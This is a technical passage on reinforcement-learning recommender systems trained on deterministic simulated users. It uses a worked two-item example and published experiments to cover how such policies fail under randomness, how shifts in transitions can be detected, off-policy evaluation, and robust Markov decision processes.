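Deterministic simulators can also take less compute, mainly because random responses require extra training to average out. Drawing a response from a known probability takes almost no compute itself. Each DARLR experiment took less than ten hours on one GPU, whereas PsyBer-Agent needed 14 days and 52 billion tokens for five million simulated tasks. Most of that difference comes from using a language model.

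Deterministic transitions also make comparisons easier to repeat. If simulated users always respond the same way, two policies that recommend the same items will get the same result. Barraza-Urbina (2021), in *Towards Creating a Standardized Collection of Simple and Targeted Experiments*, argues for testing recommenders on simple shared tasks that each isolate one difficulty. *Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users* (2021) adds that modeling realistic users is at least as hard as building a good recommender, but that simple user models can still reveal how a recommender behaves in extreme cases.

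These reasons support using deterministic users in some tests more than they support training only on them. Repeatability doesn't require determinism, because a simulator can reuse the same sequence of random numbers, and Barraza-Urbina herself recommends averaging over several episodes.

A developer can also reduce the noise while keeping transitions random. A policy's value depends only on the average reward in each state, so the simulator can return the mean reward and still sample the response that determines the next state. RecoMind already uses the predicted probability of a save as its reward. It would only have to sample the feedback it adds to the user's history instead of applying a threshold.

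## What happens when a policy trained without randomness is tested with it?

RecoMind's live trial showed that a policy trained on deterministic users can work on real ones. Such a policy can also lose most of the available reward. The outcome depends largely on whether the randomness missing from training affects some actions more than others.

### The invented example without chance

Suppose a simulator replaces every transition in the invented example with its most likely outcome. Engaged users then always stay, because even the lowest probability of staying, 0.80, is above 0.5. Showing A appears to be worth 1 / (1 − 0.95) = 20, and showing B appears to be worth 1.2 / (1 − 0.95) = 24, so the learner picks B in both periods.

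| Item | Value in the rounded simulator | True value, period one | True value, period two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 14.5 | 14.5 |
| B | 24 | 15.3 | 5.0 |

In period one, B is the right choice, but only by luck. If nobody ever leaves, the comparison depends only on reward per showing, which is 1.2 for B and 1 for A. In period two, the same comparison leads to a policy worth 5.0 when one worth 14.5 is available.

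Rounding also hides the change between the periods. If the probability of staying after B kept falling, A would become the better item at about 0.9655, but the simulator would stay the same until the probability fell below 0.5. By then B would be worth only 2.3, less than a sixth of A's value.

If an operator sees real results fall short of the simulator's forecast, that is weak evidence that the policy has chosen the wrong item. Even in period one, when B is the right item to show, it earns 15.3 instead of the predicted 24.

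### Unlikely outcomes count for nothing

Because users never leave during training, the policy can't learn that an item makes them leave. More training in the same simulator would not help, and neither would a better algorithm, because B is the best item when nobody leaves.

*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Q*bert, a video game in which a character hops around a pyramid and a single wrong action can send it over the edge. If every action works as intended, standing at the edge is as safe as standing in the middle. If each action at the edge had a 2 percent chance of sending the character over, a policy that took 50 actions there would have a 64 percent chance of losing a life.

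Rounding removes unlikely good outcomes too. In the KuaiRand sample, users clicked on about 18 percent of the videos they saw. A simulator that rounded each click probability to yes or no would record no click for most of those videos. It would also treat a video with a 40 percent chance of a click the same as one with a 1 percent chance.

### States that never come up in training

An unlikely response may do little harm in itself but lead to a state the policy was not trained on. Suppose real users skip one item in ten, while simulated users watch everything. Only 4 percent of real 30-item sessions would contain no skips. In the rest, the policy would have to choose items for histories unlike any it had trained on. A neural network outputs a choice for any history, but its training would not have made the choices for these histories good.

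Learning algorithms usually try random actions during training, which takes them into some unusual states. However, random actions don't lead to states that require an unusual response. For example, a recommender could try every item in the catalogue without ever seeing a simulated user skip an item that the simulator has them watch.

To study how much variety a policy needs in training, Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018), in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies on 1 to 100 random starting situations and tested them on 100 others. In one task, a simulated arm throws a ball into a box whose position varies. Policies trained on very few positions did worse on new ones, but five were enough to close most of the gap. When the researchers added four decoy boxes, a gap remained even after training on 100 situations.

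The experiment varied the starting states, not the transitions, so it is only indirect evidence about random responses. But it suggests that the variety a policy needs can grow quickly as the task becomes more complicated.

### Memorising a sequence of actions

In a deterministic environment, a policy can do well by learning a good sequence of actions and repeating it, without responding to the state. This was possible in the Arcade Learning Environment, a widely used collection of Atari games for testing learning algorithms. The original console had no source of random numbers, so the same actions from the same start always led to the same result.

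Machado and colleagues used an algorithm called the Brute to demonstrate the problem. It stores the sequences of actions it has tried and repeats the best one, occasionally making random changes to look for improvements. They compared it with DQN, which learns to choose actions from what is on the screen. They ran both again with "sticky actions", where at each step the game has a 25 percent chance of repeating the previous action instead of taking the new one.

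| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute beat DQN in two of the five deterministic games. Sticky actions cut the Brute's score by at least 62 percent in every game, while DQN's score never fell by more than 11 percent.

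These results show that the Brute learns well only if outcomes repeat exactly. They don't measure what happens when randomness appears only after training, because both algorithms also trained with sticky actions for the second set of scores.

Hausknecht and Stone ran a closer test in an earlier experiment, whose results Machado and colleagues reproduce. They compared two versions of another algorithm on 61 games. The version that had memorised its actions did much worse once the games became mildly random. The version trained with random disturbances scored lower in the deterministic games but handled randomness better.

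Randomising only the start of each game is not enough to prevent memorisation, since Machado and colleagues note that methods like the Brute still perform well. Many recommender simulators have the same weakness, because they draw a random user for each session but give that user fixed responses. If the policy can predict every response from the user's profile, training doesn't reward it for using them. It could learn a fixed playlist for each kind of user and keep playing it even if a real user skipped every item.

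This is less likely when the simulator contains many users whom the policy can't tell apart at first. Their early responses reveal what they like, so a policy that uses those responses gets more reward, even though each user is deterministic.

### Mistaking luck for good decisions

A learning method can also ignore the role of chance in its training data. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows this problem in methods such as the Decision Transformer. These methods train a model on logged episodes to predict the next action from the current state and the total reward the episode went on to earn. A developer then enters a high target reward, and the model picks the kind of action that preceded such rewards in the logs.

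Their simplest example has three actions, which appear equally often in the logs. One action always gives a reward of 1. Another gives 1 half the time and a large loss otherwise, for an average of −2.5. Among the logged episodes with a reward of 1, the safe action was used in two thirds and this gamble in one third. A model given a target reward of 1 chooses actions in the same proportions, so its average reward is ⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × (−2.5) = −0.17. More data would not help, because the model has already learned the proportions correctly.

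The same thing could happen in the invented example. Suppose sessions last at most 30 items and the logs come from period two. The highest possible total is 36, which requires showing B 30 times to a user who never leaves early. Only about one in 650 users would stay that long, but every logged session that earned 36 would contain only B. A model with a target of 36 would therefore always show B and earn about 6 per session on average, whereas showing A would earn about 23.

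Paster and colleagues propose a remedy called ESPER, which groups episodes so that the grouping reveals as little as possible about how chance turned out. It then replaces each episode's reward with its group's average, so a lucky gamble counts the same as an unlucky one.

| Task (best possible average is 1) | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling example | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
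| Connect Four against a random opponent | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| The puzzle game 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

CQL, which estimates the average value of each action, solved the gambling example without ESPER's grouping. So the failure in that example comes from selecting actions by the total reward that followed them, rather than from randomness in the logs alone. But CQL did worse than the Decision Transformer at Connect Four, so estimating values does not guarantee a better policy. Paster and colleagues add that most benchmarks for learning from logs are deterministic or nearly so, which may be why the problem was easy to miss.

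### Robots that meet noise after training

Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured what happens when noise appears only after training. They used PPO to teach a simulated two-legged robot to walk. They trained some policies without noise and others with noise of size 0.2, then tested all of them at several noise levels. Each score below is an average over 12 trained policies, with 20 test runs each.

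"Action noise" is a random amount added to the robot's commands. "Environment noise" means that physical conditions such as wind, friction and the robot's mass change randomly at every step. Both change the transition probabilities for a given command.

| Noise in the test | Trained without noise | Trained with noise of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Action, none | 3,679 | 3,597 |
| Action, 0.2 | 2,096 | 3,044 |
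| Action, 0.4 | 920 | 1,952 |
| Environment, none | 3,756 | 3,762 |
| Environment, 0.2 | 3,134 | 3,225 |
| Environment, 0.4 | 2,529 | 2,660 |

Action noise of 0.2 cut the score of the policies trained without noise by 43 percent, and noise of 0.4 cut it by 75 percent. Part of this loss is unavoidable, because walking is harder when the legs don't move exactly as the policy commands. The policies trained with noise of 0.2 give an idea of how much was avoidable. Tested at 0.2, they recovered about 950 of the 1,580 lost points, or 60 percent. Tested at 0.4, they recovered 37 percent of the loss, and a policy trained at 0.4 might have recovered more.

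Training with action noise barely lowered the score when the policy was tested without noise. The difference between 3,679 and 3,597 is small compared with the spread of several hundred points that Zhao and colleagues report for each score.

Training with environment noise brought no clear benefit, since the gains of about 90 and 130 points were much smaller than the spread of more than 400. These policies also had less room to improve, because environment noise of 0.2 had cut the score by only 17 percent.

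Policies trained without noise scored 3,129 in training, while those trained with action noise scored only 2,695 because the noise lowered their scores. A developer who chose the policy with the higher training score would therefore have kept the one that copes worse with action noise.

Zhao and colleagues found similar results in a broader comparison of seven variants of PPO on five tasks with four kinds of disturbance. In 18 of the 20 combinations of task and disturbance, variants with higher training scores tended to have lower test scores. Some of these correlations were close to zero, and each was based on only seven variants.

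Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025) report a similar pattern for a running robot in *Robust Gymnasium*, a collection of more than 60 tasks for testing robustness. PPO's return fell quickly as they increased the noise, particularly when the policy had not trained with any. Wibowo and colleagues calculated the 34 and 47 percent losses for action noise from this experiment's results for policies trained without noise.

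### When noise doesn't change the best policy

Randomness can lower a policy's value without making another policy better. Control theory has an exact example, called certainty equivalence, in which the best controller for a noisy system is the same as for a system without noise. (The term also has a broader meaning, which is planning with an estimated model as if it were correct.)

Let x be an object's distance from a target and u the push that a controller gives it. The next distance is x' = ax + bu + w, where a and b are constants and w is random noise with mean 0 and variance σ². Each step costs qx² + ru², so both distance and effort are expensive. For this problem, the lowest possible expected future cost has the form V(x) = kx² + c, where k and c are constants. After a push u, the expected future cost is therefore

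E[V(x')] = k(ax + bu)² + kσ² + c

The noise adds the same amount, kσ², to the cost of every push u, so the best push stays the same. The total cost still rises, by γkσ² / (1 − γ) when each later step counts γ times as much as the one before. A controller designed without noise would do worse in the noisy system than in the quiet one, but retraining it with noise wouldn't improve it.

This result requires linear dynamics, a quadratic cost, and additive noise that doesn't depend on what the controller does. Suppose the object is 10 units from the target, the controller gets one push, and the cost is the squared final distance. With additive noise, the best push is 10 whatever the variance. If instead the strength of the push is random, with a standard deviation of half its intended size u, the expected cost is (10 − u)² + 0.25u², which is lowest at u = 8. The best push is smaller because stronger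 pushes are noisier. A controller designed without noise would still push with 10, and its expected cost would be 25 instead of 20.

Item B resembles the random push because its risk of losing the user differs from A's. The earlier holiday example is closer to added noise, because both risks rose by the same amount and B stayed the better item.

Certainty equivalence also replaces the noise with its mean rather than its most likely value. Using the mean would be enough to fix the invented example. A simulator could follow 1,000 engaged users as a group and keep exactly 800, then 640, then 512 after successive showings of B in period two. Its transitions would be deterministic, but it would still give B the correct value of 5.0 per user, because the reward and the number of users who remain are both proportional to the size of the group.

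The same fix may not work for a click history, because the mean response is a fraction of a click, which no real user produces.

### When training with less noise works better

Bono and colleagues found cases in which a policy trained without added noise did better in a noisy test than one trained with that noise. They call this the Indoor-Training Effect, by analogy with a tennis player who practises indoors before an outdoor match.

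The researchers built 60 variants of Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout. To create a noisy game, they added a random number to each transition probability and rescaled the results to sum to 1. This allowed moves that the original rules forbid. They drew new noise before each game, so agents trained with noise faced the same kind of noise in the test, but with different values.

In several variants, agents trained without the added noise scored higher in the noisy test than agents trained with it. This happened with two learning algorithms and two ways of exploring, and also in a version of Pac-Man where the change was easy to interpret because the ghosts could teleport. The differences were statistically significant, but each average covered 500 agents, so even a very small difference could have been significant.

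Even the training without added noise included some randomness. Pac-Man always moved as the agent chose, but in the standard version Bono and colleagues describe, the ghosts picked randomly from their available moves. The experiment is therefore evidence that extra randomness can make training worse, not that a policy can do without randomness altogether.

The effect must come from the learning process. By definition, no policy can beat the best policy for the noisy game, so agents trained in that game did worse only because they had not found it. They had just 1,000 games to learn from, and noise makes it harder to tell from each game which actions are good. Zhao and colleagues also found that noise in training could make learning fail on some tasks. In contrast, Gu and colleagues report that PCRPO, an algorithm that learns under safety constraints, performed better with some disturbances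 than without them.

Bono and colleagues explain the difference between their variants by what the agents explored. For each variant, they calculated the share of all the state-action combinations tried in training that only one kind of agent had tried, either those trained with added noise or those trained without it. On average, this share was small where training without added noise worked better, and larger where it worked worse. In one Pac-Man maze, for example, the two kinds of agent had tried almost the same combinations, and the agents trained without added noise did better. They did worse in another maze, where the combinations tried by the two kinds differed much more.

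This explanation is plausible because training with less noise makes learning easier, but that helps only if the agent still experiences the situations it will face later. However, Bono and colleagues also report a positive correlation between the share and the advantage of training without added noise. By their definition, this would mean that the advantage grew as the agents' experience diverged. Their other comparison shows the reverse, so they may have calculated the advantage with the opposite sign.

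The type of noise may also help explain the effect. Bono and colleagues drew it from the same distribution for every action, so on average it made no action riskier than another. The best policy for the noisy game may therefore be close to the best policy for the original, much as in certainty equivalence. If so, agents trained without the noise would have had an easier learning problem and still learned most of what they needed.

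### From games and robots to recommenders

None of these experiments tested a recommender, and the losses would probably differ in size for one. A robot can often correct a slightly wrong leg movement at the next step, but a recommender can't correct anything once the user has left. Noise of 0.2 on a motor command also has no obvious equivalent in a user's behaviour. When users click on an item 10 percent of the time, the outcome of each showing is mostly random.

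The Indoor-Training Effect is an especially weak reason to train recommenders on deterministic users. Some items probably bore or annoy people more than others, so the risk that a user leaves depends on which item the system recommends, whereas the noise in those games doesn't depend on the action.

Ignoring unlikely departures is the problem most likely to carry over to recommender systems, because it comes from rounding probabilities and not from anything specific to robots or games. The problem requires only that items differ in how often they drive users away.

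The measured loss also depends on how far ahead the system plans. With γ at 0.75, as in RecoMind, A is worth 3.8 and B is worth 3.0 in period two, so wrongly showing B appears to lose about a fifth of the available value, compared with two thirds when γ is 0.95, even though the platform would lose the same number of users in either case.

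## Can a shift in transitions be detected from data?

A shift that greatly reduces a policy's value is usually easy to detect if the operator can pool data from many users. Detecting a small shift takes far more data, and in either case finding the cause is much harder than detecting the shift.

### How many observations it takes

Suppose an operator knows from long records that users stay after item B with probability 0.97, and wants to test whether this has changed. A test at 5 percent significance raises a false alarm 5 percent of the time when nothing has changed. If it also has 80 percent power, it detects a real change 80 percent of the time. With p₀ as the old probability and p₁ as the new one, the number of showings this takes is roughly

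n = [1.96 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₀ − p₁)²

| New probability of staying after B | Showings needed | Value lost by showing B instead of A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | about 2,500 | 6% |
| 0.95 | about 670 | 15% |
| 0.90 | about 70 | 43% |
| 0.80 | about 16 | 66% |

The more harmful shifts are easier to detect. A fall to 0.96 takes 2,500 showings to detect, but it only just makes A the better item, so the operator loses little while waiting.

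The formula is only approximate for small samples. For the fall to 0.80, an exact calculation gives 21 showings, with an alarm if three or more users leave. The alarm occurs 2.4 percent of the time in period one and 82 percent of the time in period two. The formula also treats the old probability as known. If the operator has to estimate it from a sample of the same size, detecting the fall to 0.96 takes about 5,300 showings in each period.

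A platform with 25 million daily users would collect 2,500 showings in a day if one user in ten thousand saw B once. A single user never supplies that many, because in period two a user sees B five times on average before leaving, and leaves only once. The operator can therefore learn that users in general have become quicker to leave, but not that a particular user has. Users click more often than they leave. Detecting the earlier example's fall in click rate from 0.10 to 0.06 takes about 390 showings, little more than the 332 videos a day that the TikTok users in Masood and colleagues' study watched. But each showing would be of a different video, so the test would have to assume that the user's interest had fallen equally in all of them.

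A large catalogue makes detection harder. KuaiRand has about 156 random showings per video, enough to detect a fall from 0.97 to 0.90 but not from 0.97 to 0.95. Testing all 7,583 videos at the 5 percent significance level would also produce about 380 false alarms if nothing had changed.

Checking the same item again every day adds more false alarms. CUSUM (cumulative sum) is a method designed for continuous monitoring. After each showing of B, the operator adds ln(0.20/0.03) = 1.90 to a running score if the user leaves, or ln(0.80/0.97) = −0.19 if the user stays. The score resets to zero whenever it would become negative. With an alarm threshold of 4, three departures within 11 showings raise an alarm. In period one, false alarms occur about once in a thousand showings. In period two, the alarm comes after about 18 showings on average. Raising the threshold makes false alarms exponentially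 rarer, while the delay grows only in proportion to the threshold.

### Comparing what happened with a prediction

In the invented example, a detector only has to count departures. But the state of a robot or a real user may consist of dozens of numbers, and hardly any state occurs twice. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Haider, Roscher and colleagues, 2023) therefore compares each observed next state with the predictions of a learned model. Its detector, PEDM, trains five neural networks on data from normal operation. Each network takes a state and an action and predicts a normal distribution over next states. PEDM draws 200 next states from each network, and its score is the distance from the observed next state to the nearest of the 1,000 draws.

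They tested PEDM on four simulated control tasks. At a random moment in each episode, they changed the robot's mass, altered its actions or pushed it with an outside force, all of which change the transition probabilities. The table gives the AUC, which is the probability that a disturbed step gets a higher score than a normal one and would be 0.5 for random guessing.

| Task | PEDM, minor disturbance | PEDM, severe disturbance | Best of eight other detectors, severe disturbance |
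|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.65 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.53 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Pusher | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Reacher | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.78 |

PEDM did little better than guessing at detecting minor disturbances, but these changed the policy's reward by at most 1 percent, so missing them did little harm.

PEDM's score is poorly suited to users who respond at random. After B there are only two possible next states, "engaged" and "gone". A thousand draws from an accurate model of period one would almost certainly include both, so the nearest draw would always match what happened and the score would stay at zero in period two. The score measures whether an outcome was possible, so it misses a shift that changes only how often each outcome occurs.

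A score based on the probability of each observed outcome does change under such a shift. If the score is −ln P(s'|s,a), computed with the period-one model, a departure after B scores 3.5 and a stay scores 0.03. The average over many users rises from 0.13 in period one to 0.73 in period two.

### Disturbances that build up over time

A one-step comparison can also miss a disturbance that is small at each step but persists, such as a smudge on a camera lens. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, tested detection with noise that was independent from step to step until a random moment, then depended on its earlier values. Their detector, DEXTER, calculates a large set of statistics for each part of the state over the last ten steps, and scores how easily random splits of the data separate these statistics from normal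 ones. A second version adds CUSUM, with a threshold that 1 percent of normal episodes should exceed.

When the correlated noise affected the state itself, and therefore the transitions, PEDM's average AUC was 0.57. DEXTER did better in 11 of 12 settings, with AUCs of 0.73 to 0.88 on CartPole but only 0.51 to 0.70 on Reacher. PEDM was far better on severe disturbances of the older kind. With CUSUM added to both, PEDM detected these disturbances within three steps on CartPole, while DEXTER took at least 50.

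*DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) replaced DEXTER's statistics with the average over the window and the similarity of the latest value to the earlier ones. Training took about two seconds instead of 20 minutes, and the AUC was higher than DEXTER's in 10 of the 12 settings with correlated noise in the state.

Some of these scores may depend little on the disturbance. A detector that responds to the disturbance should have a higher AUC when the disturbance is larger. But in nine of ten comparisons on CartPole and Reacher, DEXTER had a higher AUC for minor disturbances than for severe ones. In seven of ten comparisons on Pusher and Reacher, DEEDEE's AUC was the same to two decimal places for minor and severe disturbances.

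One possible explanation is that scores drift during an episode even when nothing is wrong. Because the disturbance always comes after the normal steps, a score that rises with time will appear to detect it. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) removed this advantage by comparing each disturbed step with the same step of a matching undisturbed run. One detector's AUC in a simulated lunar lander then fell from 0.90 to 0.54.

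The same researchers compared 15 detectors in six environments in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026). When they compared later steps with earlier ones, eight of the 15 seemed to find a change in runs that had none. With matched steps, the best average AUC was 0.958, from a detector that compares each transition's probability under a forward model with its probability under a backward model. At a threshold that caught 95 percent of disturbed steps, this detector also flagged 12.8 percent of normal ones. A simpler version without the backward model did about as well and detected disturbances sooner, so Mittag and colleagues recommend it.

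### The spread of predicted returns

Another approach monitors the policy's predicted returns. *Detecting Environment Changes via Quantile Spread in Quantile Regression Deep-Q Networks* (Stan, 2025) used a learning algorithm that predicts a distribution of future returns instead of an average. In a deterministic version of CartPole, the predicted returns were close together under familiar conditions. They stayed close together after a small change in the pole's length but spread out sharply after a large one.

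This would probably work less well for a recommender. Real users' returns vary widely even without a shift, because some users leave early by chance. The forecast also depends only on the current state and action. A longer pole soon puts CartPole in unfamiliar states, but engaged users have the same recorded state in periods one and two, so a trained network would make the same forecast for them in both.

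None of these detectors was tested on recommender data. *Testing Stationarity and Change Point Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) comes closer to an operator's problem. It presents a test for whether the process behind an existing dataset changed over time, and applies it to data from a study of medical interns. An operator could test a recommender's log for the same kind of change, although a log covers far more states and actions.

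### Does detection make a system safer?

An alarm is useful only if it comes in time and leads to a better action. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024), in *Can you trust your Agent?*, tested this with a simulated robot arm that moves a box to a target. The policy succeeded in 99 of 100 normal episodes. They then made the box larger or heavier, replaced it with a sphere, placed it near the table's edge or made it move. In 198 of 500 disturbed episodes, the arm dropped the object dangerously.

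The three detectors they compared did well by the usual measure, with average AUCs of 0.89 to 0.90. The researchers then replayed each dangerous episode to find the last moment when stopping the arm would have prevented the drop. Stopping could have prevented 151 of the 198 drops. On average across the five disturbances, the detectors raised the alarm in time for only 52 to 65 percent of the preventable drops, with false-positive rates of 81 to 85 percent. PEDM caught 98 percent of preventable drops with the large box but 29 percent with the moving one.

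Part of the problem is that 1 percent of normal steps exceeded the threshold. If steps were independent, an episode of 50 normal steps would have a 39 percent chance of at least one false alarm. The detectors also respond to anything unfamiliar, whether or not it is dangerous.

A false alarm may be less harmful for a recommender. In the invented example, the safe response is to show A. If nothing has changed, this loses 0.8 points per user, whereas continuing to show B after the shift loses 9.5. If the choice were permanent, switching to A would be worthwhile once the probability of a shift exceeded about 8 percent. A platform that waited for strong statistical evidence would often switch too late.

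### Different causes, similar data

Suppose the operator's records show that the share of users who stay after B has fallen from 0.97 to 0.80. At least three explanations fit, and each calls for a different response.

| What happened | Best response |
|---|---|
| Every user became more likely to leave after B | Show A |
| Newcomers, who stay with probability 0.70, now make up two thirds of the audience, and regulars always stay | Show A to newcomers and B to regulars |
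| A logging fault records 17.5 percent of the users who stay as gone | Repair the log and keep showing B |

An operator who monitors only revenue has even less information about whether transitions have shifted, because the value of showing B would also fall from 15.3 to 5.0 if users behaved as before but B earned 0.39 per showing instead of 1.2.

If the platform recorded rewards and next states separately, it could distinguish a change in rewards from a change in transitions. Comparing newcomers with newcomers and regulars with regulars would reveal a change in the audience. This works only for characteristics the platform records, so a change in users' unrecorded tastes would still look like a change in behaviour.

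A detector can also raise a false alarm because of gaps or errors in its model. Haider and colleagues point out that even in an unchanged environment, a situation may be unfamiliar because training never explored it or because the model learned it badly. For example, when a platform introduces a policy that favours rarely shown items, its dynamics model will make more errors on those items, and a detector may report a shift even though users' behaviour has not changed.

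Mistaking the cause of a shift can make the shift worse. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* gives the example of a robot that can walk or run to complete a daily task. Walking earns a reward of 8 and running earns 10, but running wears out the motors and lowers the next day's reward for both. A method that attributes the decline to outside causes will choose to run every day, because running always earns more that day, and will keep wearing out the motors.

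### Estimating a policy's value from old logs

An operator would prefer to know how a new policy will perform before any user encounters it. Off-policy evaluation estimates this from logs that another policy produced. A common method is importance weighting, which gives more weight to logged sessions that the new policy would have been more likely to produce. If the old policy is β and the new one is π, the weight of a session is

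Π π(a|s)P(s'|s,a) / Π β(a|s)P(s'|s,a) = Π π(a|s) / β(a|s)

where the products run over the steps of the session. The transition probabilities cancel, so the operator doesn't need to know them. But they cancel only if they are the same for both policies. If the log comes from period one and the new policy will run in period two, each stay after B needs an extra factor of 0.80/0.97, or 0.82, and each departure a factor of 0.20/0.03, or 6.7. Without these factors, the method estimates the value of showing B as 15.3 when it will be 5.0, however large the log.

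The weights also become extreme in long sessions. Suppose the old policy chose A and B with equal probability, and the operator evaluates a policy that always shows B. A session that showed B ten times gets a weight of 1,024, and any session that showed A gets a weight of zero.

The method of Shimizu and colleagues can't supply the missing factors, because their model has no transitions between states. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* presents a method called OPEN, which handles both sequences of decisions and changes that the system itself causes. OPEN forecasts a policy's performance without estimating the transition probabilities.

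OPEN first uses importance weighting to estimate what the new policy would have earned in each past episode. These estimates form a series, but its trend reflects the damage or benefit that the old policy caused. In the robot example, a log of mostly running would show the reward for walking falling, although it would not have fallen if the robot had walked. OPEN therefore applies a second weight. If J_i is the new policy's performance in episode i, Ĵ_i is its estimate, and ρ_i is the weight for everything the old policy did in that episode, then

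E[J_(i+1) if the new policy runs in episode i] = E[ρ_i Ĵ_(i+1)]

for a given state of the environment in episode i. OPEN then learns how each episode's performance depends on the one before, and extends the series into the future.

In this last step, noise in the estimates of earlier performance makes that performance's effect look too small. If the noise had nine times the variance of real performance, the estimated effect would be only a tenth of the true one. OPEN reduces this bias by replacing each estimate with a prediction based on the previous one, which removes much of the noise.

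The method assumes that the way performance changes stays constant, and that a policy's current performance and what the system does are enough to predict its next performance. It also assumes that the old policy had a reasonable chance of taking any action the new one would take, and that successive performance estimates are correlated.

The first assumption is the hardest for a recommender to meet. It could hold if showing B tires users at a steady rate. It would fail if a rival service opened for the first time, because nothing in the log would show how users respond. Two audiences can also have the same value today but different futures, for example if one is tired and recovering while the other is fresh but losing interest.

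The researchers tested OPEN in simulations of the walking robot, a car whose engine wears out, diabetes treatment, and air ambulance dispatch, but not of a recommender. A standard method that ignored change became more biased as the change grew faster. A method designed only for change from outside causes did better, and OPEN generally did better still, even in the diabetes simulation, where all the change came from outside. But OPEN's estimates could vary widely when change was fast.

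### Offline tests that leave out transitions

Many tests of recommenders don't estimate long-run value. In *Taming the Dynamics of Recommender Systems*, Deffayet (2024) reviewed papers from major conferences between 2017 and 2022 that used reinforcement learning to recommend sequences of items. Of the 24 that tested their systems on logs, 22 measured how well the system predicted the next item a user interacted with.

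In such a test, the system always receives the recorded history, so its recommendations never affect the next state. The score therefore does not depend on the transition probabilities, and a policy that would drive users away in period two could score as well as one that would keep them.

Deffayet also criticises the test for rewarding systems that imitate the choices users made under the old policy, even if better items were available, and for scoring the whole ranking when users see only the top. A system may rank the recorded item highly but still put first an item whose value it greatly overestimates. This mistake can't be detected from the log if no one in that state ever saw the item. Importance weighting avoids these problems in principle, but its errors may be correlated with the errors made in training. A policy trained and evaluated with the same weights can look optimal regardless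 of how good it is.

### What live tests can show

A randomised live test avoids most of these difficulties. The platform assigns some users to the new policy and others to the old one over the same weeks. A holiday or a rival's promotion then affects both groups, so any difference between them too large to be due to chance must come from the policies.

The result applies to the weeks of the test. A test in period one would correctly favour B, but B is the wrong choice in period two. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* notes that past averages can mislead even when they come from the same policy that will run in the future.

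A small test can also miss a change that full deployment would cause. In the retraining example, users became more likely to leave after B as its share of all recommendations rose. If 1 percent of users saw only B and the rest saw only A, the probability of staying after B would be about 0.968, and B would look like the better item. Showing B to everyone would lower that probability to 0.80.

A longer test helps if the operator looks at more than the overall average. *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance* recommends treating performance as a time series, so that a decline after a shift is visible. A platform could also keep a small, randomly chosen group on a fixed policy for years. A new policy could not directly cause a change in that group's behaviour, although people leaving the group could. Repeating a randomised comparison of policies each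 season would show whether the same policy remains better, but only under conditions that have already occurred.

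## Can a policy be trained in advance to withstand changed transitions?

A developer who expects conditions to change can plan for a range of transition probabilities instead of a single estimate. The resulting policy usually performs slightly worse in familiar conditions but degrades less in new ones. How well this works depends mostly on which transitions the developer includes in the range.

### The best policy for the worst transitions

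A robust Markov decision process replaces the single set of transition probabilities with a collection of possible ones, called the uncertainty set. A policy's value is its return under whichever member of that set is worst for it, and the aim is to maximize this worst-case value. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, traces the idea to 1973. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) credits the model to Iyengar (2005) and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005).

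An ordinary Bellman equation sets the value of a state equal to the reward for the best action plus the discounted expected value of the next state. The robust version, which He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction*, attribute to Iyengar, uses the least favourable probabilities for each action:

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s,a) + γ · min over P of Σ P(s'|s,a) V(s') ]

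In the invented example, suppose the probability of staying may lie anywhere from 0.95 to 0.98 after A, and from 0.80 to 0.97 after B. A departure always costs the platform money, so the worst case is the bottom of each range:

V = max{1 + 0.95 × 0.95V, 1.2 + 0.95 × 0.80V}

This can be solved by repeated substitution. Starting from V = 0, the right-hand side gives 1.2, then 2.11, then 2.91. B has the higher value in the first two rounds, when the calculation covers only one or two steps and a departure loses little value. A has the higher value from the third round on, and V converges to 10.3. Always showing B is worth 5.0 in its own worst case, so A is the robust choice.

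The value of 10.3 is a floor, and A will usually earn more. In period one A is worth 14.5 and B 15.3, so choosing A, the robust option, gives up about 5 percent of the best value. In period two A earns 9.5 points more than B would. The floor also holds if the probabilities change within their ranges during a session, because no step can be worse than the calculation assumes.

### Choosing the worst case separately

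The calculation took the bottom of A's range and the bottom of B's range independently. This is valid if the set is (s,a)-rectangular, meaning that the probabilities for each state-action pair can take any value in their range regardless of the values for other pairs. An s-rectangular set can also link the probabilities for different actions in the same state, but not those for different states.

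Suppose one of two rivals will open, and the operator doesn't know which. The first would lower the probability of staying after A to 0.80 and leave B at 0.97. The second would lower B to 0.80 and leave A at 0.98. An (s,a)-rectangular set has to allow both drops at once. That makes A worth 4.2 and B worth 5.0, so the robust policy shows B. An s-rectangular set can specify that only one drop will happen. The best policy then shows B at random about 51 percent of the time, and it is worth 7.0 whichever rival opens.

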